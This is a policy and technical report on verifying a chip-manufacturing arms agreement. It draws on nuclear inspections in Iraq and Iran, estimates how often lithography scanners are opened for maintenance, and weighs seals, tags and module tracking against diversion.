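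On October 31, 1998, Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether, and the inspectors left in December. Inspectors did not return until November 27, 2002. Over the next 16 weeks, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that the UN had not inspected before. The inspections ended in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC later wrote that with more time it could have settled many of the questions that came up.

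### The workshops in Iran

Inspectors in Iran monitored fewer sites and had a narrower goal, which was to establish how many centrifuge parts Iran had made. The most important parts are rotors, the thin tubes that spin, and bellows, the flexible sections that some rotors need. A country with a hidden stock of them could assemble a secret enrichment plant. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers therefore covered the manufacture of these parts as well as the uranium. Iran had to declare the machines that made the parts, including flow-forming machines of the general kind that UNSCOM had monitored in Iraq, and let the IAEA monitor them continuously.

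The deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal on February 23, 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The cameras stayed in place, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over if the parties restored the deal. The cameras could still be useful to the agency later, but it could no longer use them to monitor current production.

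In June 2021, an attack that Iran described as sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where four IAEA cameras were monitoring the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The attack destroyed one camera and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. Inspectors who examined the remains found that the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing. Iran agreed in December to let the agency install replacements, but the record of the workshop now lacked several months of footage, as well as any earlier footage stored only on the missing medium.

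Iran went further in June 2022 and had the agency take down cameras at its nuclear sites amid a dispute over the deal. In March 2023 the two sides agreed to put some back. Work was under way that spring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*, but inspectors still could not see recordings made since February 2021, so the new cameras did not yet give them a better view of the sites.

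### Why new cameras could not fill the gap

The recordings from before June 2022 might have filled part of the gap if Iran had handed over the complete set and the agency could confirm that nobody had altered them. No recordings existed for the months when no cameras were running. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

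A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why starting again does not help. Suppose that inspectors have verified 1,000 rotors when the record stops, and that the workshop can make up to ten a day. After 300 days the host could have as many as

1,000 + (10 × 300) = 4,000 rotors.

If the country then shows inspectors 2,500 rotors, it could be hiding anywhere from zero to 1,500 more. Even if a camera installed that day counted every later rotor perfectly for ten years, the uncertainty would still be 1,500. Inspectors can reduce it only by finding evidence about the gap in monitoring, such as purchases of raw materials, the machines' operating logs or workers' testimony.

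Such evidence can help a lot when the host does not control it. In Iraq, UNMOVIC found that more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks had been involved in the weapons programs before 1991, and Iraq could not destroy their records. But such reconstruction rarely gives an exact number. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and years of excavation, interviews and laboratory tests never fully confirmed its account of how many there had been. Georgia Tech's *What happens when a country seeks to develop a peaceful nuclear energy program?* likewise says that inspectors who regain access in Iran may still be unable to establish what happened while they were away.

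A fab does not make its own scanners, so inspectors could recount them after a gap in monitoring. If they suspected that a module was missing, they could check ASML's records of what it had supplied and repaired. A factory that builds scanners would be much more like the Iranian workshops. If inspectors lost sight of a Chinese scanner maker for a year, they would not know how many machines it had built, as with Iran's rotors, and each undeclared machine could print chips for decades.

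Chips made during a gap would pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a fab finished 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month and got 50 working chips from each, it could hide up to 500,000 chips in a month without a reliable count. That is far more than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Hidden chips would at least matter less over time because they are short-lived, unlike Iran's enriched uranium, which will not wear out.

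### The collapse of access in 2025 and 2026

Until June 2025, the IAEA could still inspect Iran's declared nuclear sites, even though it had lost track of the centrifuge parts. Israel began bombing those sites on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA (2025) told its board that September that inspections had stopped completely for the first time since Iran's safeguards agreement came into force.

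Inspectors regained some access after Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo on September 9. By mid-November, they had visited the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but none of the bombed sites. The IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the damaged sites, including an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

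War broke out again on February 28, 2026, and attacks hit more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* that in November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of further attacks. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September, but Iran had still not let them into the sites bombed in 2025.

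The loss of the workshop record may matter more because inspectors have never seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the IAEA about the day before the bombing started. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the other enrichment plants. If Iran has undeclared rotors from the years without a camera record, it could use them to equip a plant like this one. A complete record up to June 2025 would at least have limited how many undeclared rotors there could be.

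The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the halt in inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling," as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has an interest in keeping inspectors out, and it had been withholding recordings for more than four years before the attacks. But the attacks stopped the inspections in June 2025, and inspectors had been due to visit the Isfahan plant on the day the attacks began.

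Iran also told the agency that it was worried about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Iraq had suspected that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for hostile governments, and UNMOVIC, its successor, acknowledged a strong perception that the United States had influenced UNSCOM. A fab's location is public, so cameras there would add little to what an attacker knew about where to strike. Images showing which machines were working or where critical modules were stored could be more sensitive.

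### What a host could gain by leaving a fab agreement

When a host ends monitoring, inspectors keep any images that have already left the country. Iran's recordings stayed in Iran, so the agency lost access to everything from February 2021 onward, including months when the cameras were working normally. If cameras in a fab sent their images to the inspectorate every day, it would lose only about a day's images if the host suddenly withdrew. The withdrawal would also be obvious at once, and because an advanced chip takes months to produce, other governments would have some time to respond before many new chips were finished.

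A host that withdrew from the agreement could also lose the use of its EUV scanners, which need constant servicing. If the Netherlands, where ASML is based, were a party to the agreement, it could stop the company's engineers and spare parts from reaching the fab. Iran built its own centrifuges and did not depend on a foreign company to keep them running. A host that made its own scanners would be in a similar position, so this pressure would weaken as China's lithography industry grew.

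The inspectors in Iraq had stronger backing than a chip inspectorate could expect. They had the right to go anywhere at any time, under a mandate the Security Council imposed after Iraq's military defeat. UNMOVIC judged that inspectors would have been unlikely to achieve even limited success without military, political and economic pressure from the council's permanent members, and that Iraq took advantage whenever those members disagreed. In an agreement led by the United States and China, those two countries would be the most important hosts, and as permanent members each could veto any council action against it. The other parties would therefore need to agree in advance on what to do if the images stopped arriving, and on whether to treat a bombed or flooded fab differently from one whose owner had switched off the cameras.

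## How often is a lithography machine opened, and why?

By a rough estimate, a recent EUV scanner is opened 15 to 45 times a year and an immersion DUV scanner 10 to 25 times. Each visit in which engineers open the housing counts as one opening, however many panels they remove. Chipmakers do not normally publish how often they open their scanners, so the estimate is based on what ASML and its suppliers have published about how long some parts last, how long they take to replace, and what share of the time the machines are fit for use.

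### The parts of an EUV scanner

EUV light starts with a carbon dioxide laser in the sub-fab. Its pulses travel up to the source vessel, a vacuum chamber on the fab floor, where a droplet generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. One pulse spreads each droplet out, and another turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light (Fomenkov, 2019, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*). A curved mirror 65 centimeters across, called the collector, then focuses the light into the rest of the scanner.

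The illuminator shapes the light and directs it onto the mask. The projection optics, a set of mirrors, shrink the mask's pattern and project it onto the wafer. One moving stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer, and robotic handlers load both. ASML builds all of these as separate modules, and *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists them.

The parts close to the tin need the most maintenance. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel keeps most of the tin off the collector mirror, but the mirror still gradually loses reflectivity. Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that ASML said a collector lost 10 percent of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing. Two years earlier, Fomenkov gave a rate for the NXE:3400B scanner that works out to 30 percent over the same number of pulses.

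How often a fab replaces the collector depends on how much lost light it will accept. A machine that fired all year would need about eight collectors if each were replaced after a 10 percent loss. The collector lifetimes ASML quoted in 2016 ended only when the mirror had lost 40 to 50 percent of its reflectivity, the industry site SemiWiki reported. If the 2021 rate stayed constant, a collector would take about six months to lose 40 percent, so the machine would need two a year. Real machines do not fire continuously and would need somewhat fewer, though the newer NXE:3800E fires more often.

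Estimates for the droplet generator vary even more. EUV Litho, which organizes workshops on EUV lithography, reported in 2019 that the generator's running time had risen from 80 hours in 2013 to 1,500 hours, and expected 4,000 hours the next year. Fomenkov put the 2019 average in customers' fabs at just over 700 hours. This figure may be lower because many machines still had older versions. A generator needs replacing about 12 times a year if it lasts 700 hours, about six times if it lasts 1,500, and about twice if it lasts 4,000.

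Replacing parts has also become much faster. Swapping a collector took 120 hours on the NXE:3300B, 50 on the NXE:3350B and 28 on the NXE:3400B. ASML began shipping the NXE:3400C in 2019 and designed it to bring the swap below eight hours, although that figure came from its own factory. By 2016 ASML had cut the time to replace a droplet generator from 14 hours to eight.

### The parts of a DUV scanner

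The laser in an immersion DUV scanner produces DUV light directly, by passing an electric discharge through gas in a chamber. Lenses then focus the light through a thin layer of water onto the wafer. The scanner has no tin, collector or vacuum vessel, but its laser chamber and the surrounding optics wear out after tens of billions of pulses.

ASML's subsidiary Cymer (2017) said that its immersion lasers had needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy fab. A new chamber design extended this to 40 billion, or about ten months at the same rate. Photonics Media (2020) reported that Cymer's later XLR 960ix can run for a year between scheduled services. These intervals depend partly on replacing several parts in one visit. In the GT61A laser, made by the Japanese company Gigaphoton, two mirrors last 12 billion pulses and the amplifier chamber lasts 30 billion,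 according to Thomasnet's *ArF Light Source Targets Immersion Lithography Tools*. If engineers replaced each part only when it reached its limit, they would have to visit more often.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in April 2026 that DUV machines in China needed specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provided it on site. This is probably a fair guide to the frequency of major services, but it leaves out smaller jobs.

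Many of the smaller jobs involve parts near the water and the wafer, some of which engineers can clean without taking anything out. *Immersion defectivity study with volume production immersion lithography tool* (2007) describes liquid cleaning for a contaminated machine. On older Nikon scanners, manually cleaning the wafer table, the surface that holds the wafer, could take up to two hours. Nikon's *NSR Maintenance Streamlined With New WT Cleaning System* describes an automatic cleaner that leaves the wafer holder in place.

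A worn wafer table has to be removed and replaced. ASML's dry XT machines are older DUV scanners that do not use water. According to the master's thesis *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, customers may buy replacement tables for these machines from another supplier, in which case ASML may not know about the swap. An inspectorate that relied on ASML's service records for these machines would therefore miss some openings.

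### Cabinets, vacuum and modules

Some jobs, such as adding tin to an EUV source, require engineers to open only an outer cabinet. A writer for EUV Litho who visited ASML's factory in 2019 described a new system that engineers can load with solid tin bars without depressurizing the chamber. A source that fires 50,000 droplets a second, each 27 micrometers across, uses about 300 grams of tin a day. If each refill added three kilograms, the source would need one every ten days, or about 36 times a year. Each refill would break a seal on the cabinet door but leave one on the vacuum vessel intact.

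Work inside the vessel breaks the vacuum, even if every module stays in the machine. Engineers then have to pump the air out again and check that the source works properly, so they have a strong reason not to open the vessel unnecessarily. Removing a module can also break the vacuum. To swap the collector, engineers open the cabinet and the vessel and take out the mirror. They also remove a module when they replace a droplet generator, but the vessel could stay under vacuum if a valve closed it off first.

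The machine's design affects how much of it engineers have to open for the same job. On earlier EUV scanners, they had to dismantle a large part of the machine to reach the collector. The NXE:3400C has one door for swapping the collector and another for servicing the vessel. A collector swap might therefore break many seals on an older machine but only a few on a newer one.

DUV light does not need a vacuum, so the main distinction on a DUV scanner is between opening a cabinet and removing a module. The laser often stands in the sub-fab, well away from the scanner, so engineers can replace the laser's chamber without opening the scanner's housing.

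### How fabs account for a machine's time

Most published figures concern time, not openings. Fabs and equipment makers commonly use SEMI E10, a standard from the industry association SEMI, which divides a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap:

- **Productive:** the machine is processing wafers.
- **Standby:** it is ready to work but has nothing to do.
- **Engineering:** it could work normally, but engineers are using it for experiments.
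- **Scheduled downtime:** it is unavailable because of planned work, such as cleaning or calibration.
- **Unscheduled downtime:** it has failed.
- **Non-scheduled time:** the fab had not planned to use it, for instance during a holiday shutdown.

Tallo, in *Data-driven continuous improvement in the sub-fab is critical for HVM EUV lithography*, defines availability as uptime divided by operations time. In terms of the six states, that is:

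availability = (productive + standby + engineering) ÷ (total time − non-scheduled time)

A machine can be down without anyone opening it. Engineers may restart the software to fix a fault, or wait two days for a spare part. Tallo, who works for the vacuum company Edwards, points out that a failure in the pumps or exhaust treatment on the floor below, called the sub-fab, can also stop an EUV scanner. Repairing a pump there would not disturb a seal on the scanner.

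A fab's logs can count a machine as available while it is open. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* advises fabs to record time as downtime if production could not have used the machine, even if engineers were working on it. A fab that recorded it as engineering time would report a higher availability than it should. An inspectorate comparing seal records with a fab's logs would need to know how the fab recorded such time.

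### An estimate of openings per year

At the end of June 2021, availability ranged from 75 to 95 percent across the EUV scanners in use, according to Chen. After talking to ASML, SemiWiki reported that availability in 2022 averaged a little under 90 percent for EUV scanners overall, about 93 percent for the newer NXE:3600D, and about 95 percent for DUV machines. At 93 percent, a scanner scheduled to run all year would be down for 613 hours.

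If the machine needs two to eight new collectors and two to six new droplet generators a year, that is 4 to 14 replacements. At eight hours each, they would take 32 to 112 hours, leaving at least 500 hours for all other maintenance, faults and waiting.

Converting those hours into openings requires assuming that the average stop lasts between eight and 24 hours and that engineers have to open the machine in half of the stops. For the DUV scanner, the estimate also assumes one or two laser services a year, each lasting a day.

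| | Recent EUV scanner | Immersion DUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, 2022 | 93% | 95% |
| Downtime per year | 613 hours | 438 hours |
| Replacements of source or laser parts | 4–14 | 1–2 |
| Other openings (assumed) | 12–31 | 9–24 |
| Total openings per year | about 15–45 | about 10–25 |

Engineers would thus open the EUV scanner once every eight to 24 days on average. Tin refills would add to this if engineers did them while the machine was running. The range would rise to between 28 and 77 openings a year if every stop required one, and fall if engineers saved up small jobs and did them together.

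Fabs have good reason to do several jobs during one stop. *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) cites an average downtime cost of €72,000 an hour, based on a 2014 figure, and reports that a chipmaker can take up to 27 days to recover from a 24-hour stop.

The wear figures date from 2019 to 2021, so the estimate may be too high for the newest standard EUV machines. It is probably too low for ASML's high-NA scanners, a new generation of EUV machines with larger optics that print finer patterns. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that these scanners were available only 84 percent of the time in July 2026. At that rate, a scanner would be down for about 1,400 hours a year, more than twice the downtime in the table. ASML aims to reach 90 percent availability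 in the last quarter of 2026 and 93 percent later. Only ten of these machines were running by September.

ASML could replace this estimate with a figure much closer to a count. In *Data-driven Priority Setting for Improvements on Service Procedures and Sequences*, Van Santen (2024) used the company's service data to rank improvements to its EUV maintenance procedures, based partly on how often each procedure was carried out, how long it took and how many engineers it needed. With those frequencies and a list of the panels opened in each procedure, an inspectorate could work out how often each panel would be opened.

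Inspectors could also learn of many openings in advance. ASML has been developing models that predict maintenance up to three months ahead, according to PyData (2022), a conference for data scientists. Breakdowns would still happen without warning, and ASML's engineers respond to them day and night.

### Upgrades to installed machines

Engineers also open scanners to improve them. In the first half of 2025, ASML completed many upgrades that brought NXE:3800E scanners in customers' fabs to 220 wafers an hour, according to its *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025). By April 2026, the company had raised the model's throughput to 230, according to *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026). Installed DUV machines are upgraded too; in 2018, Cymer said it had fitted technology from its newest laser to four light sources already in use and planned to upgrade seven more by the end of the year.

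An upgrade can look like a routine repair. Maas and colleagues describe a collector with higher reflectivity that helped an NXE:3600D reach 185 wafers an hour in a demonstration, compared with its specified 160. Installing one would break the same seals as replacing an old collector with an identical one. If an agreement limited a fab's output, inspectors would need to know which version was installed.

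Redesigned parts often reach machines gradually. Neefs and colleagues compared replacing an old part in every machine at once with waiting for each one to fail. In their case study of an ASML component, waiting was generally better, and reworking the old parts to the new design was better than scrapping them. Two scanners of the same model might therefore contain different versions of a part for years, and a module that left one fab for repair might return to service in another.

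### Etch and deposition tools

Etching and deposition machines need their chambers cleaned more than scanners do, because both processes leave residue on the chamber walls. Engineers have to clean or replace the affected parts before flakes fall on the wafers. *Service products*, from ASM, a Dutch company that makes deposition tools, lists regular maintenance, part cleaning and a maintenance robot.

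Breakdowns add to these planned openings. *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) found that models using sensor data and alarms could predict the timing of etch tool failures more accurately than past averages could. Such predictions would give inspectors more notice, but the machines would still need cleaning.

How often a chamber needs cleaning depends heavily on the process. A tool with four chambers that each needed opening once a month would have 48 chamber openings a year, not counting breakdowns. That is slightly more than the top of the range for an EUV scanner. A fab with 200 such tools would have 9,600 openings a year.

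## What can stay sealed while part of the machine is taken out?

An inspectorate can seal the whole scanner, one module, or a connection that the machine needs. A repair breaks only the seals that are in the engineers' way. If they replace the collector mirror through its own door, for example, a seal on the projection optics stays intact. A recent EUV scanner probably needs 15 to 45 openings each year, and the choice of what to seal determines how much of the record survives them.

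### Where to put the seals

| Boundary | Claim it supports best | Work that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole housing | Nobody has altered the machine | Almost any repair, and perhaps a tin refill |
| Frame and floor anchors | The machine has not left | Moving or re-leveling the machine |
| Projection optics | Nobody has altered or removed the optics | Repair or replacement of the optics, and some upgrades |
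| Laser, gas or power connection in the sub-fab | The machine is idle | Any restart, including a test run |

Seals around the whole housing cover the most equipment but last the shortest time, because opening the housing would always break at least one of them. The seals would also have to leave permanent gaps, because a working scanner has to take in wafers and masks.

A cable seal between the frame and the floor would survive nearly all maintenance, but it would not show whether anyone had removed modules. On EUV scanners, the seal would partly duplicate ASML's own monitoring. ASML told US officials that it can automatically detect a loss of connection to any machine in its EUV fleet, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). The seal would still give the inspectorate evidence that did not come from ASML. It would be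 more useful on DUV scanners that ASML no longer services, and on the 26 retired EUV machines, which presumably no longer send the company any data.

The projection optics are probably the best module to seal in a working machine. Engineers have good reason to leave them alone because, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the German company Zeiss takes months to make and align the mirrors. Inspectors could put seals across the joints between the optics and the frame, so that nobody could remove the module without breaking one. They would still need ASML's service data to learn how often engineers have to open those joints.

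Seals on connections in the sub-fab are useful for showing that a machine is idle. If inspectors blocked the path of an EUV scanner's laser beam with a metal plate and sealed the plate in place, the scanner could not produce EUV light. To get around the plate, the host would need another beam path or another laser. According to Fomenkov, the laser has to deliver about 21 kilowatts to the tin droplets in a 250-watt source. The writer for EUV Litho who visited ASML's factory described the laser as much larger than the scanner.

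A seal on a power switch or gas valve would be easier to bypass, because the host could run another cable or bring in gas cylinders. DUV lasers are much smaller than the EUV drive laser, so the host might install a second one. Inspectors should therefore also seal the wafer entrance on an idle DUV scanner.

On a working EUV scanner, inspectors could combine a frame seal, passive seals on the optics, and electronic seals on the doors that engineers use most. Replacing the collector would then interrupt the seal record only for the source vessel.

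### What makes a scanner the declared one?

A scanner that uses two to eight collectors a year will use 20 to 80 in a decade, and engineers may also replace its stages, sensors and laser in that time. The inspectorate therefore needs a rule for deciding whether the machine on the fab floor is still the one the host declared.

The simplest rule ties a scanner's identity to its frame, but a host could keep the frame and improve everything attached to it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, Chinese fabs have bought wafer stages, optical parts and sensors on secondary markets to repair or upgrade their DUV scanners. Some parts came from machines dismantled outside China. A tag on the frame would still match after such a rebuild, even if the scanner could now print finer patterns or process more wafers.

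Tying a scanner's identity to its most valuable module causes a different problem. If engineers moved the projection optics from scanner A to scanner B, the inspectorate would have to record that scanner A had moved to scanner B's location, although its frame and most of its parts had not moved.

An agreement could avoid both problems by treating location and contents separately. Inspectors would use the frame to count and locate scanners, and a list of tagged modules to record what each contained. A scanner would still count as the one declared as long as documented exchanges explained every difference between its current module list and the original. If the optics moved from scanner A to scanner B, both would keep their identities, and the record would show that A was missing its optics.

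The record would need an entry for each module with its type and version, the maker's serial number, reference images of its tag, its current location and the date of every move. Eight modules would cover an EUV scanner's main functions: the drive laser, source vessel, collector, droplet generator, illuminator, projection optics, mask stage and wafer stage. The record would therefore cover 2,512 installed modules across the 314 EUV scanners in service, plus spares. If fabs exchanged each scanner's collector two to eight times a year, they would make 628 to 2,512 exchanges in total. Reading one tag on the old collector and one on the new each time would require at most about 5,000 readings a year, compared with the more than 24,000 seals the IAEA verified in 2025.

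The record would have to cover all fabs and repair centers, because repaired modules are reused. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation* gives a 2025 reuse rate of 90 percent for parts returned from customers and ASML's own factories. A module removed from a fab in Taiwan might next be installed in South Korea, where inspectors would need its history.

### How to tag a module

Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* describes a tag that Sandia developed for counting nuclear missiles under arms control treaties. Its designers assumed that a determined adversary would have the tag for years, and Tolk notes that for some systems one might spend several million dollars to copy a single tag.

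The tag consists of flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, in a clear adhesive that inspectors apply to the object. The flakes settle at random positions and angles. Under a small light they produce a pattern of bright points, and when the light moves, a different set of flakes lights up. A forger would have to place thousands of flakes at the right positions and angles.

To check the tag, an inspector places a reader within about a millimeter of its original position and takes pictures under at least two lights. Software removes the background, aligns the new images with the old ones, and subtracts one from the other. If the tag is the same, little light remains. Tolk found that experienced people could reliably match prints by eye, but could not detect the small shifts in a careful counterfeit. Inspectors also need to examine the tag under a hand-held microscope for signs that someone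 has lifted it. The adhesive should hold firmly enough that the tag breaks into small pieces when peeled, although loose fragments would be a problem in a cleanroom.

The original reader has to dock with a frame around the tag, which could be awkward in a cramped machine. *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a version for complicated shapes, with a reader that does not touch the tag.

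Inspectors could measure the texture a module already has, such as tiny irregularities in a cast or machined metal surface, instead of adding a tag. The IAEA's laser system for uranium cylinders works this way. The method adds no material to the scanner, and a host cannot peel the texture off. But in 1992 Tolk cited a principle from Don Bauder, a Sandia colleague, that a forger can duplicate any surface feature at the magnifications practical for field use. Measurement and copying have both improved since then, so an inspectorate would need new tests before relying on texture alone.

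Repairs would also alter some surfaces. Tin builds up on a collector's mirror, and refurbishment may change the surface further, so inspectors would do better to measure the mirror's metal mounting. That would identify only the mounting, so someone would have to record the change if a repair center fitted a different mirror to it.

ASML or the host might refuse to have anything attached to a sensitive module. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues revisit an idea for nuclear warheads, whose owners may consider ordinary tags unsafe or intrusive. The inspectorate gives the host one token for each permitted item, and the host keeps the token near the item instead of attaching it. If inspectors arrive at short notice and find more items than tokens, the host has more items than it is allowed. Inspectors could use this method to limit the number of projection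 optics in a fab, but not to tell whether the host had swapped one set for another.

Tags would work best if ASML planned for them when designing a module, as Tolk recommends for tagged equipment generally. ASML could reserve a suitable surface on each module, and inspectors could take the reference images at ASML's factory, so that the record begins before the host handles the module.

### What inspectors check when modules move

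Before a module leaves for repair, the verifier checks that its tag matches the one listed for that scanner. The module then goes into a crate with its own seal, and the repair center reads the tag again on arrival. An overdue module would prompt an inquiry. If the host says a module is beyond repair, the inspectorate should see the remains or witness their destruction before closing its entry.

When a module arrives, the verifier compares its tag with images from the factory or repair center and checks that the crate's seal is intact. The verifier also notes the module's version, in case the exchange is really an upgrade, and checks that no other fab currently lists the same module, since a duplicate could mean someone copied the tag.

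Inspectors can then check the fab's total for each type of module:

expected stock = previous stock + arrivals − departures

Suppose a fab with ten scanners has ten installed collectors and four spares in March. By June it has received 12 more and sent 11 away, so it should have 14 + 12 − 11 = 15. If inspectors can account for only 14, one is missing, even if each exchange looked normal. The calculation relies on the repair center confirming that all 11 arrived, because otherwise the host could keep a collector and claim to have shipped it.

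### An example: exchanging a collector

Consider a recent EUV scanner with one electronic seal on the collector door, another on the vessel's service door, and passive seals on the projection optics. A camera faces the collector door. An exchange might go as follows:

1. On Monday, the host tells the inspectorate that it will replace the collector on Thursday, and gives the tag numbers of the old and new ones.
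2. On Thursday morning, inspectorate staff check remotely that the camera has a clear view and that the seal has recorded no earlier opening.
3. At 6:10 a.m., an engineer opens the seal's fiber loop. The seal records the time and triggers the camera.
4. The engineers open the door and remove the old collector. If carrying it through the camera's view takes ten minutes, a picture every five minutes should capture it twice.
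5. In front of the camera, an engineer reads the tags on both collectors with the inspectorate's reader. The old collector then goes into a crate, which the engineer seals.
6. The engineers fit the new collector, shut the door and reconnect the loop. The seal records the closing at 10:40 a.m.
7. If the engineers had to cut any passive seals to reach the collector, they fit new ones and photograph them.
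8. Over the following weeks, a reviewer compares the notice, seal log, pictures and tag readings. ASML confirms that the old collector has arrived, and an inspector examines the seals on the next visit.

The whole job would take longer than the four and a half hours between opening and closing. Fomenkov counts repair time from the first diagnosis until the machine has recovered, and after closing, the engineers would still have to restore the vacuum and test the source.

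If all the records match, the inspectorate has good evidence that one declared collector replaced another and that the door stayed shut before and after the work. The records would not show everything the engineers did inside the vessel, where they might have measured parts or fitted a small component. The intact seals on the optics and service door would limit how far into the machine the engineers could have gone.

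The tag reading is the weakest step because the host's staff carry it out. An engineer could read the tag on the declared collector and then install a different one while a colleague blocked the camera's view. Staff should therefore read the tag beside the open door and keep the collector in the camera's view until it is inside. Once the door is shut, inspectors cannot easily check the tag until the next exchange. ASML could then read it at the repair center and compare the collector's wear with the number of pulses the scanner had fired. A large mismatch would suggest that the host had used the collector in another machine, but inspectors might get this evidence six months late.

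### Why the type of seal matters

Suppose the collector door had a passive seal instead, inspectors visited on March 1 and June 1, and the same exchange took place on March 18. In June, the inspectors would find a broken seal, or a replacement that the host fitted, with no record of when the door was open. The seal evidence would leave up to 92 days uncertain, compared with four and a half hours for an electronic seal.

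The host could avoid this by waiting for an inspector, but a day's wait would cost about €1.7 million at the €72,000 an hour that Neefs and colleagues cite. ASML's *Customer support* puts the cost of downtime at thousands of euros per minute, which comes to at least €2.9 million a day. Fabs would not accept such delays several times a year for each scanner. An inspector living near the fab could handle planned exchanges, but breakdowns at night would be harder to cover.

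With an electronic seal, engineers can start a repair at once only if the rules allow it. The IAEA requires an inspector to verify such a seal before anyone detaches it. A fab agreement would have to allow a remote check instead, and specify what happens if the connection is down when a scanner fails. It might let the host go ahead with the repair in that case, as long as the seal stored its log for inspectors to examine later.

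Passive seals are still suitable for the frame and projection optics, which are likely to be opened rarely enough for an inspector to attend each time. An inspectorate would gain little by putting electronic seals on every panel.

### Working, idle and stored machines

Seals are easiest to interpret on equipment that nobody needs to open. A scanner in storage doesn't use tin or wear out collectors, so there are few innocent reasons for a broken seal. The inspectorate could seal the scanner's crates and put a camera in the room, much as the IAEA combines two methods at the dry storage facility in Brazil. This is a strong reason to use seals mainly on idle and stored machines, although both kinds raise problems.

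If the owner wants to be able to restart an idle scanner quickly, engineers may have to keep the vacuum pumps running and fire the source now and then to test it. Each test would break a seal on the laser's path. With one test day a month, an inspector would have to attend 12 times a year or accept a record from an electronic seal and a camera. Shutting the machine down completely would avoid these visits, but restarting it might be slow and uncertain.

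A stored scanner is easier to remove because the difficult work of taking it apart and packing it is already done. A host could load the crates onto trucks long before an inspector was due to check a passive seal, so stored scanners need remote alarms even though people rarely open them. Inspectors also have to read the module tags before the crates close, because a seal on a crate shows only that the contents have not changed since then.

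Sealing a whole scanner works best when it is idle or in storage. But if engineers never need to touch the projection optics, a seal on them can last as long in a working scanner as in a stored one, and a broken seal means much the same in both. An agreement that allowed chipmaking to continue could therefore use seals to protect the scarcest modules, though it would need other evidence of what the scanners were printing.

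### Could a host build a second scanner from diverted modules?

A host might try to acquire another scanner one module at a time. It could report that a wafer stage had failed, order a replacement, and keep the old stage, which might be working or easy to repair. If it repeated this with other modules in several scanners, it might eventually have most of the parts for an undeclared machine, even though each removal would look like ordinary maintenance.

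Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that Chinese engineers have already used parts from older ASML scanners to build a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. According to TechSpot, engineers bought older components on secondary markets, and the wider project also used parts from ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, many of them bought at auction in China.

Shilov argues that an EUV scanner is too complex for anyone to build from spare or scrap parts. Gilli and colleagues say this would be so hard because the machine has to coordinate thousands of processes, often within tolerances smaller than an atom, and small errors in alignment or temperature can spoil the chips. Still, it seems too strong to call the task impossible for a host that had diverted a full set of working modules from the same model. The host would start with far better parts than a team working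 from scrap, though it would still have to align them and get the software running without ASML's help.

The inspectorate does not need to track every module perfectly to prevent this. The number of complete scanners a host could assemble from diverted parts is limited by whichever essential module it has least of:

possible extra scanners ≤ the smallest number of any essential module

A host that kept six collectors, four droplet generators and two wafer stages, but no projection optics, could not complete a machine. Collectors are the hardest modules to track because they move so often, but losing count of a few would matter little if the inspectorate could account for every set of optics. The inspectorate should therefore put its best tags and seals on the optics.

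This limit fails if the host can get the missing module elsewhere. A Chinese company might learn to make adequate EUV optics, and diverted ASML modules could then supply the rest of the machine. The limit is already weak for older DUV scanners, because second-hand optical parts are available and nobody has a complete inventory of them. Diverted modules could also keep an undeclared scanner running or let engineers study a part they want to copy.

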